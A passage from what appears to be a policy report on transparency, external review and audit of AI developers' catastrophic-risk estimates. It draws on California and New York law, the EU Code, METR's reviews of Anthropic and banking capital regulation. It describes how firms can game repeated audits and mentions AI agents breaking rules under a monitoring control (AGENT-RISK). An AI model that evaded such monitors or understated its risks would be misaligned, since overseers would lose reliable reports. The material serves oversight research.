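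The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. A penalty that small will deter a large company mainly through the publicity it brings.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk limits a developer's choice of baseline. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public could already find in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore subtract what people could learn from textbooks and websites, but not what they could learn from a competitor's chatbot. This means companies can't each excuse the information their own model provides by pointing out that other models provide it too.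 The definition has no similar rule for practical help, such as running an attack.

New York's law is very similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amending bill, also published by the Senate, repeats California's rules on summaries, redactions and misleading statements almost word for word.

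New York's law differs from California's mostly in enforcement. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the confidential summaries on internal use, which are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. Large developers fund the office, which may help it hire people who can question a company's methods. Companies' frameworks must describe how they handle thresholds and assessments "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't contain. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

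### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, broadly the large-scale dangers those models pose. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that developers may show they comply with the Act by other means.

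A company that signs the Code writes a model report for the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to Delaney and colleagues, the report includes a description of how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. It also includes a "detailed justification" for finding the risks acceptable and a description of the company's security measures. Under the Code, the company also explains how it ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's capabilities, so the AI Office should learn far more about methods than the American laws require companies to disclose.

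Signatories also accept the general principle that these methods will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This restricts developers more than a duty to disclose does. A company that tested a model with an outdated scaffold would have to show that the test conclusively ruled out the risk. Because researchers still disagree about which methods are best, the principle is easier to use for excluding poor methods than for choosing between good ones.

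The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Outside researchers who want to recalculate a result therefore usually have to rely on what the company chooses to release.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or have the model recalled. It can also fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

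### Which choices would become visible

The table shows whether each set of rules would make a developer reveal the choices examined earlier, assuming the developer discloses only what it must. The columns for internal use and the EU show what a regulator would see, and the other columns show what the public would see.

| Choice | *Declare and Justify* | STREAM | Internal-use proposal | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code |
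|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Partly: the developer must defend it as adequate | Yes | Yes, in the annex | No | Yes |
| Excluded runs | No | No | Probably, with the scoring criteria | No | Probably, with the scoring method |
| Curve fitting and smoothing | Partly, if a forecast depends on it | No | Probably, in the annex | No | Probably, if the justification depends on it |
| Time window for measuring progress | Partly, if a forecast depends on it | No | Probably, in the annex | No | Probably, if the justification depends on it |
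| Statistic compared with a threshold | No | Yes | Probably, in the annex | Partly: the framework describes how the developer assesses thresholds | Probably, in the justification |
| Threat scenarios | Yes | Partly: the scenario behind each test, but not those left out | Yes, for misbehaving models and insiders | Partly, in summaries | Yes |

The laws that apply in the United States require the least disclosure, partly by design. California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower, with "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". A company that operates in the United States and the EU could still write one detailed report for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines material from the EU Code and SB 53.

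Even complete disclosure of a choice doesn't stop a developer from making it. A company could state that it used private tasks, corrected for noise and compared the median with its threshold, and then use the lower result to justify releasing the model. Disclosure works only if somebody, such as a regulator, customer or rival, reacts to it. It has worked for METR's time horizons, because METR released enough data for Nguyen and Fithian to try another method and publish different numbers. Readers of a system card usually can't do this, because they have neither the individual scores nor the model version the company tested.

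Requiring developers to publish the results of the alternatives as well as their choice would help more. STREAM comes closest to requiring this with its item on other test conditions, but a developer can satisfy that item by explaining why it tested none.

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large company can be fined for breaking its own safety framework. But the company writes that framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it promises only to consider "relevant evidence", almost any method will comply, and Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments of this kind were common. A more specific promise exposes the company to more risk of a penalty, so the laws may encourage companies to keep their frameworks vague.

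## External review and audit

Readers of a system card usually can't recalculate a developer's results, but an outside reviewer with special access might be able to. To catch a favourable assumption, the reviewer needs to see the unredacted evidence, including any calculations the developer left out of its report. The reviewer also needs to be able to repeat the analysis with different modelling choices, because rerunning the developer's code unchanged would only reproduce the effect of its assumptions. The reviewer must also be free to publish disagreements, or the public will hear only about the reviews that went well.

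Anthropic did not publish the elasticity it used in April to convert staff productivity into research progress. A reviewer would have needed that figure, as well as Anthropic's conclusion, to try other plausible values and report how much the result changed.

### Three kinds of checking

People often use "review" and "audit" interchangeably, but the terms describe different arrangements.

| | Internal audit | External review | Audit |
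|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Staff who did not write the assessment | An outside organisation | An outside organisation |
| Access | Potentially everything | Whatever the developer grants | Rights defined in advance |
| Criteria | The company's own policies | Largely the reviewer's judgement | Stated criteria |
| Payment | Salaries from the company | Depends on the arrangement | Usually a fee from the audited company |
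| Independence | Managers can overrule the findings | Depends on the agreed terms | Rules on conflicts of interest |
| Result | A report to managers or the board | Comments, which may be public | A published opinion |

For its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to an external reviewer, METR, and to its own internal Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Internal reviewers can see far more than external ones, but their employer decides what happens to their findings.

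Anthropic's policy also says the company will commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is closer to an audit and has stated criteria, but it covers only procedure. A company could pass by writing every required report on time, even if it based each one on a convenient assumption.

### METR's review of the February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone.

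METR was persuaded by evidence from elsewhere, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so it isn't available to reviewers who are advising on whether to release a model, or who are reviewing one that only the company's staff can use.

METR graded Anthropic's reasoning on five claims and said whether it agreed with each.

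| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |
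| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the first claim, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR graded no problem "critical", its harshest grade, which it reserves for problems that make it significantly disagree with a main conclusion. If METR accepts a conclusion because of outside evidence, a weak argument for that conclusion can therefore be graded no worse than "significant". METR says that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some problems critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough.

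#### The staff survey

Anthropic's main evidence was its survey of 16 staff on whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

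The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey told staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, the company's next safety level, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor. Having run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, it was more concerned that staff might be unable to estimate AI's effect on their own work accurately, let alone what a model they had barely used might do with better tools.

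METR also found a mistake that no outside reader could have spotted. Anthropic had followed up with the five people whose first answers suggested that the model met the threshold, then reported that none of the 16 believed it did. But one of those five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

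The error affected one answer out of 16 and hardly changes the weight of the evidence, but it made the result look unanimous. METR learned of the error only because Anthropic described the follow-up conversations in correspondence. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, but it could not check this against the original messages.

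#### Acceleration before full automation

Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR's most important objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it automates all of it. For example, models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction.

By Amdahl's law, if execution takes up 90% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 5.3 times as fast, even if choosing a research direction takes as long as before. Shortages of computing power would reduce this figure, but it could fall by more than half and still be above 2.

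Anthropic's policy, rewritten in the same month, already defined the threshold by the pace of progress. Anthropic tracked its pace and summarised the results in the report, but it based its main argument on full automation, which is easier to rule out. METR could have made this criticism from the public text alone, because it concerns the structure of the argument.

METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that if its models could not automate AI research, they could not automate dangerous work in biology or other sciences either. METR thought the assumption was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in some of those fields. A single reviewer may therefore be unable to assess every assumption in a risk report.

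#### What Anthropic agreed to change

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections, stating that one survey respondent had never directly answered the question and adding "modest" to its description of the improved tools staff were asked to imagine. The survey had asked about modest improvements, and leaving the word out made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

METR removed these two problems from an updated version of its review but did not change its verdict. The corrections made Anthropic's description of the survey more accurate but did not make the survey better evidence. METR (2026) published both versions and recommends the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it. Each version has an appendix on the differences between the two, so readers can see what the reviewers caught.

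For later reports, METR also recommended larger surveys with neutral wording, a description of how long respondents had used the model, and measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient the company's algorithms are and how much it spends on different parts of its research. Anthropic had METR's draft list of disagreements by 25 March. Its survey on Mythos Preview, published two weeks later, involved no follow-up conversations but still had only 18 respondents.

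### Access, timing and control

METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished text on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. METR's conclusions covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so when the review was finished, they didn't apply to Anthropic's most capable model.

For the review, Anthropic gave METR an internal critique of the report, some results from its own checks for faster research, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. METR could also use information from an earlier review, including five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had far more information than the public, but it mostly received Anthropic's accounts of its evidence and could not rerun the survey with different questions.

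Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's entire review, but it did not do so, and it removed nothing from the text. METR was free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. Even so, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication has a reason to soften criticism. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only sensitive information.

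Redaction worked differently in METR's other reviews of Anthropic. For the 2025 pilot, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what the public was missing. METR also saw the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The February risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Anthropic had instead left out most of the underlying evidence, and METR did not assess whether it should have. A company that omits evidence can avoid the scrutiny it would face for redacting it.

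METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know that they can judge those conclusions from the public text. METR could not offer the same assurance about its heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic.

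In a letter released by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked whether Anthropic would publish METR's full findings on three incidents, and by what date.

All these reviews depended on the company's honesty. After the 2025 pilot, METR said it had to assume good faith on many claims and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. It could find gaps in the material Anthropic provided but had no way to search for information Anthropic had left out.

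### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires external review of a risk report only when two conditions are met: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that a reasonable outside researcher could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar".

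The first condition is also circular. The judgement that most needs checking is whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it depends on disputed choices about trends, causes and elasticities. If Anthropic makes those choices in its own favour and concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, the policy does not require anyone outside the company to examine them.

In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an external review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The trust can do this even if Anthropic believes its models are below the threshold. The Next Web and the blogger thezvi both noted that the trust had not used this power when the August report came out. Thezvi wrote that, in the trust's place, he would at least request a review next time.

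METR later reviewed the August report's section on automated research and thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. External review exists to bring out such disagreements, but Anthropic could have avoided this one under the policy's compulsory rule alone.

When a full review takes place, the policy gives reviewers better terms than METR had in the spring. They receive the risk report without redactions, except those needed to obey the law or protect the company's legal rights. They assess whether the information is adequate, the reasoning is sound and the public redactions are justified, and they comment on where they disagree and how to reduce the risk. They can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

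Anthropic's policy does not promise external reviewers the data, code or model they would need to recalculate the results, though Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions. Reviewers could object to an elasticity of 0.19 if the report gave it, but they would have to ask for the figure if the report gave only the result.

Reviewers also have little time. Anthropic will ask them for public comments within 30 days, whereas METR's spring review took nearly twice as long from start to finished text and covered only one section. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and reviewers receive it within a week after that. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may later require this.

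Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also says it should not pick a team that relies "entirely" on AI companies like itself for its income and standing. An organisation that earned 80% of its income from AI developers could meet that wording but would still have a strong reason to please them. The selection rules don't specify who pays for a review.

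Few organisations have the expertise to review developers' risk estimates, and Anthropic admits that there are no well-established bodies or procedures for doing so. Stricter rules on independence could leave nobody to do the reviews. If all developers paid into a common fund run by a third party, reviewers would not have to give favourable reviews to win their next contract, but the fund would not create more experts.

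### Audit laws and voluntary pledges

The disclosure laws in California and New York don't require outside review of a developer's calculations. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. But Anthropic reported on six new models between February and July 2026, and at that pace an annual audit would mostly examine assumptions about models the company had already replaced.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and the state's AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors. A register makes auditors easier to identify and discipline, but they would still have to decide which elasticity or curve to accept. If certification protects developers in court, they have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

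In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and developers have no common standard for a good risk estimate. One auditor might accept METR's standard time horizon for Opus 4.6, while another might insist on the lower figure from private tasks.

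In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Unlike visiting reviewers, embedded evaluators could be present while staff analyse results, and so see which assumptions the staff try, in what order, and which they drop. Whether this works will depend on which meetings and files the evaluators can see and what they may publish. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to share their view of what is reasonable.

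### How a company could game repeated audits

Regular audits give a company time to learn what its auditors check. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms to publish regular reports and undergo annual independent audits. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a simplified system of this kind to test how well different audit rules work against different ways of misreporting.

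In the simulation, a company reports a score between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. A higher score is better for the company. The auditor checks some of the rounds, learns the true score in each, and raises an alarm if:

|reported score − true score| > 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here r is the reported score and n is the number of cases it is based on. The right-hand side allows for chance variation. For a reported score of 0.5, the auditor tolerates a gap of 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100.

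Burnat and Davidson ran each combination of tactic and audit rule 30 times. The table shows the average round in which the auditor first raised an alarm, with rounds numbered from 0.

| Company's tactic | Audit of every third report | Four audits on randomly chosen dates, known to the company | Audit of every third report, with a minimum of 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 points to every report | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
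| Add 5 points only when no audit is due | never | never | never |
| Report the highest of five estimates | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Add 5 points and cut the cases from 1,000 to 100 | never | never | 2.0 |

A company that knew the audit dates could report honestly on those dates, inflate every other report and never be caught. When the dates were secret, the auditor caught the company in every run, on average in round 1.3 if it inflated every report and in round 2.1 if it tried to guess the dates.

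Shrinking the evidence worked because the same 5-point exaggeration fell within the wider tolerance for a small sample, so auditing more often would not have helped. A minimum sample size did help, although it would also penalise an honest company that had only a few cases to report. For a survey of 16 people, such as Anthropic's, the same formula would give a tolerance of about 25 points around a result of 50%.

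Reporting the highest of five estimates most closely resembles choosing a convenient assumption. Each estimate is honest, with a typical random error of 4 points. On average, the highest of five such estimates exceeds the truth by about 1.16 times the typical error, or 4.7 points. The average gap in the simulated audits was 4.5 points, so the company gained almost as much as it would have by adding 5 points.

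Stricter statistical tests also slow detection. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each audit has a 19% chance of wrongly accusing an honest company at least once in four audits. Correcting for this kept the overall false alarm rate at or below 6.5%. But with audits of every third report, the correction delayed detection from round 2.7 to round 4.2, on average, for a company that picked the best of five estimates.

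These results describe the rules of the simulation and are not evidence of how real companies behave. Burnat and Davidson chose values that would trigger each tactic, gave the company no costs or penalties, and did not estimate how common the tactics are. They also let the auditor learn the true score. An auditor of AI risk can't look up the true probability of a catastrophe, only compare the developer's estimate with others. A developer that picked the best of five defensible figures would therefore be much harder to catch than in the simulation.

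### Random checks

A reviewer with limited time can't recalculate every result in a long risk report. If the company knows which results the reviewer will check, it can be less careful with the rest. Choosing the results at random keeps the company from knowing, as secret dates did in the simulation.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that journals, conferences and funders check the data and code behind a random sample of AI safety papers. A lottery would also select a fixed share of the claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, or that justify releasing a model. An independent team would then reproduce these claims or try to refute them. Researchers would publish digital fingerprints of their files so that any changes made before a check could be detected.

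Independent checking appears to be rare in this field. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be as high as 28%. Navaie also coded the papers alone. A larger study, with two people coding each paper, is in progress.

The proposal concerns research papers, but a regulator could apply it to risk reports. Suppose a report contains 20 calculations, four of which depend on an unusually favourable assumption, and a reviewer recalculates five at random. The chance of picking at least one of the four is 72%. If only one calculation depends on such an assumption, the chance of picking it is 25%. A single input can determine whether a developer has crossed a threshold, as the elasticity might at Anthropic. A reviewer should therefore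 always check the calculations that determine whether the threshold has been crossed, and select from the rest at random.

A random check has to try other reasonable methods as well as reproduce the published figure. A reviewer who only repeated METR's standard analysis of Opus 4.6 would get the same time horizon and could declare it correct, without discovering that other reasonable methods give much lower figures. The reviewer would therefore need either a mandate to choose alternative methods or a list of the ones to run.

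## Standard assumptions and limits on developers' own models

A reviewer can catch a favourable assumption only after a developer has made it. Rules could also narrow the developer's choice beforehand or limit what it gains from choosing well. There are four main ways to do this:

- The developer commits to its methods before it sees the results.
- The developer publishes the results of every reasonable method.
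- A regulator prescribes common inputs and scenarios.
- A regulator sets a floor under the developer's own estimate.

The best evidence on how such rules work comes from banking. Regulators have let banks calculate some of their own safety requirements for years, and economists have measured how the banks used that freedom.

### How banks use their own risk models

A bank funds its loans partly with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the state. Regulators set a minimum amount of capital, and banks usually prefer a low minimum because raising capital is expensive.

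Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, regulators in 1988 sorted loans into a few broad groups, each with a fixed risk weight. Riskier loans within a group paid more interest but needed no more capital, so banks had a reason to prefer them. To address this, Basel II let banks use their own risk models from 2007.

A bank that uses the standard method needs €8 of capital for an ordinary unsecured company loan of €100. A bank that uses its own model estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts this estimate into a capital requirement. The requirement is €5.19 if the estimate is 0.38% and €6.09 if it is 0.54%. An outsider could hardly dispute a difference of 0.16 percentage points for any one company, but it changes the requirement by about 17%.

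Supervisors have to approve each model, and a bank must already have used it internally for at least three years. But many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors can't examine every choice closely.

### How far German banks underestimated defaults

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied model-based bank regulation in Germany. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the model-based method, but those 45 made about half of the loans. These banks moved their loans to the new method in stages. They also estimated default risk for the loans they had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

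The researchers could therefore compare estimates for the same company in the same year. A company's chance of default should not depend on which of a bank's portfolios its loan is in. Yet the estimates were 22–29% lower in portfolios where they determined how much capital the bank needed.

Actual losses on the loans with lower estimates were similar or higher. In a smaller sample with interest-rate data, banks also charged higher rates on these loans, which suggests they knew about risk they weren't reporting. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of the loans, an increase of 76%.

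The error was largest where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction.

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a bank's estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to the new method, but the underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform. They do not describe this as fraud. Staff may have left out unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers, so that an approved model gave a low answer without anyone altering it. Other explanations are possible, but poor forecasting alone doesn't easily explain why the errors were larger at banks that were short of capital.

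Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, similarly found that among banks that lent jointly to the same borrowers, those with less capital reported lower risk.

### Backtesting

Banks also model the risk of the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. Regulators check it by backtesting, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened. They count the exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than its forecast, and raise its capital charge if there are too many in a year. BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, publishes the current multipliers:

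| Exceptions in a year | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

With 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. It has an 11% chance of producing five or more, but would produce ten or more only about once in 4,000 years. If a bank reports a figure 20% too low and its gains and losses follow a normal distribution, it should expect about eight exceptions and has only a 10% chance of staying in the green zone.

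In this example, backtesting usually catches the bank, but the penalty is mild. If the capital charge is the reported risk times the multiplier, eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 1.88 and the bank's charge to 0.8 × 1.88, or about 1.50, which is what an honest bank would pay. The bank stops saving money but keeps what it has already saved. In the amber zone, it also faces closer scrutiny and has to show that its model is sound.

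A bank that is short of capital today may accept that exchange. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks do, using 497 quarterly observations of 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013. Their method relies on the fact that a bank taking more risk should report a higher value at risk, but its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. More frequent exceptions therefore mean that the reported figure was too low, however much risk the bank took.

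When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter. This accounts for each bank's usual accuracy and for market shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, the increase would mean that the weaker bank was understating its risk by about 20%.

Another explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the financial crisis, so they lost equity and their models failed at the same time. Begley and colleagues tested this using the border between the green and amber zones, because a bank that expects to land in the amber zone anyway has less to lose from another exception. Such banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks that could still expect to stay green. Banks with many past exceptions may have worse models, but the gap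 was still about fivefold among banks close to the border. The main weakness is that only 24 observations were on the amber side.

The average bank had 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, well below the 0.63 that an accurate model would produce, so banks were, if anything, overstating their risk. From 2007 to 2009 the average rose to 1.52, so the models' good record in calm years had not shown that they would work in a crisis.

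### Committing to methods in advance

For AI, the STREAM reporting standard calls for developers to report whether they decided before the test what a score would mean, and Reed and colleagues recommended specifying in advance which results would be worrying. These proposals cover how developers interpret scores, but not which curves they fit or which runs they discard.

A fuller commitment would also state the scaffold, the number of attempts, how the developer will treat cheating, the curve it will fit, and the statistic it will compare with its threshold. The developer would have to make this commitment before the first informal tests. Developers test snapshots of a model during training, so a developer that waits until training ends may already know which method gives the lower score.

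The commitment could still allow improvements, such as Anthropic's change to its threshold for the virus-protocol trial. If a rule had required developers to report results under both the old and new methods, Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview would also have shown that the model met the original threshold.

The German banks had effectively committed to their models in advance, since they couldn't change an approved model without permission, yet their estimates for new loans were still too low. A fixed formula leaves room for judgement in its inputs. An AI developer could likewise commit to a staff survey and a formula for research progress, then influence the result by choosing whom to survey and which answers to follow up.

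### Publishing every reasonable result

A developer that can't justify one method over another could publish the results of all of them. The table does this for the speed-up of AI research, extending the earlier elasticity calculation to other productivity uplifts. Anthropic's April figures correspond to a fourfold uplift and an elasticity of about 0.19.

| Productivity uplift | Elasticity 0.19 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
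|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 8-fold | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Nine of the 12 results are below Anthropic's threshold of 2. This doesn't mean the chance of being below it is 75%, because the combinations aren't equally likely and a developer could add more low values to the list. The elasticity is the first input to question, since all three results that reach 2 assume a value of at least 0.4.

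METR has published its time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 under many alternative methods. Emmerson and colleagues' website similarly lets readers change how it combines safety scores. In their small survey, 15 of 21 participants agreed that the website encouraged them to try other settings. In both cases, outsiders chose the alternatives. A developer that draws up its own list of alternatives can leave out a method that gives unfavourable results, so a reviewer should be able to add to the list.

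The number of possible combinations also limits this approach. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations. A computer can work through them quickly if they only involve reanalysing stored scores, but nobody could repeat a trial with biologists that many times. For elicitation, then, a developer could realistically publish only a few alternatives.

### Common inputs and scenarios

Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to model risk through detailed scenarios that account for how the steps depend on each other. Independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with preset risk limits when deciding whether to certify a system for use. The proposal draws on five industries, including finance. It would standardise the kind of analysis but deliberately leaves policymakers to decide how much risk is tolerable and how to design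 the institutions.

A regulator could go further and prescribe some of the numbers. Many inputs to a risk estimate don't depend on the developer's model, such as how many groups would attempt an attack, how often they succeed without AI, and how much damage they do. Governments hold much of the relevant intelligence, and there is no good reason for two companies to use different values. Each developer would then estimate only what its own model and safeguards change. If two similar models got very different risk estimates, the difference would have to come from the few inputs the developers estimated themselves.

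California's SB 53 fixes one such input by not letting developers count information from other AI models as already available to the public.

Bank regulation provides some evidence that setting standard values for some inputs helps. Under the simpler version of the model-based method, banks estimate only the chance that a borrower defaults, and regulators set standard values for the amount outstanding and the share of it that the bank would lose. Under the advanced version, banks estimate all three. Behn and colleagues found a much larger gap between capital requirements and actual losses under the advanced version. But banks chose which version to adopt, so the extra discretion may not explain the whole difference.

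A prescribed list of scenarios could also discourage developers from looking for others. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting developers add scenarios that raise the total estimate, but not remove any from the list.

### A floor under the developer's own estimate

The latest Basel reforms limit how much a bank can gain from its own models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital requirement, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives 100, a bank whose own models give 50 has to use 72.5, while a bank whose models give 80 uses 80. South Africa's regulation, which Acts Online reproduces, requires the "higher of" the two amounts.

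The floor removes any reason to lower an estimate from 72.5 to 50, but a bank whose true figure is 100 could still report 80. That shortfall is as large as the one Begley and colleagues calculated for trading risk.

The floor would matter more for the safest-looking German loans. Banks held €1.9 of capital per €100 of these loans, while actual default rates implied €6.1. If the floor applied to these loans alone, it would be €5.8, which is 72.5% of the standard €8. But it applies to a bank's total, so high requirements on other loans can offset low ones.

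A floor on AI risk estimates would need a standard method that produces a comparable number, but developers mostly express their overall risk in words. The laws in California and New York leave the estimate to the developer. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement that includes a limit on acceptable risk, but a company that underestimates its risk can meet a limit more easily. A floor would make that company use a higher estimate.

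Regulators could apply the idea to a single input sooner. For example, they could bar a developer from assuming that its filters stop more than 95% of attackers unless outsiders had confirmed a higher figure. A developer that had assumed 90% could then at most halve its estimated risk by raising that figure, whereas without the cap it could cut the estimate tenfold by claiming 99%. The rule would also deny credit to a company whose filters were better than 95% until outsiders had tested them.

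### What regulators could check instead of catastrophes

Backtesting works for banks because they make a new forecast every trading day. AI developers can't backtest an estimate of catastrophic risk, because years without a catastrophe provide little evidence of whether the estimate is accurate. But the estimate depends on smaller forecasts that regulators or reviewers could check.

| What the developer forecasts | How to check it |
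|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests that its filters stop | Outsiders plant test requests in ordinary traffic |
| How much a model helps beginners with a difficult task | A trial that starts after the developer has recorded its forecast |
| How the next model will score on dangerous-capability tests | Comparison with the scores when that model arrives |
| How often an AI agent will break its rules | Records of its actions and live tests |

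The arithmetic for value at risk also applies to a developer's claim that its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests. If the claim is true, the filters should miss an average of 2.5 out of 250 planted requests. If they actually stop only 97%, there is an 87% chance they will miss at least five. Filters that were switched off would miss all 250, so a monthly test that covered contractors' traffic would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers long before eleven months had passed.

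Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a forecast of this kind in *AGENT-RISK*. They studied an AI agent that runs commands on a computer while a second model scores how risky each command is. They asked how often the agent would still break the rules if a new control refused risky commands and let the agent try something else. They could not determine this from records of 7,200 earlier runs, because nothing had refused the agent's commands in those runs. So they restored saved copies of the runs at the points where the control would have refused a command, and reran only what followed.

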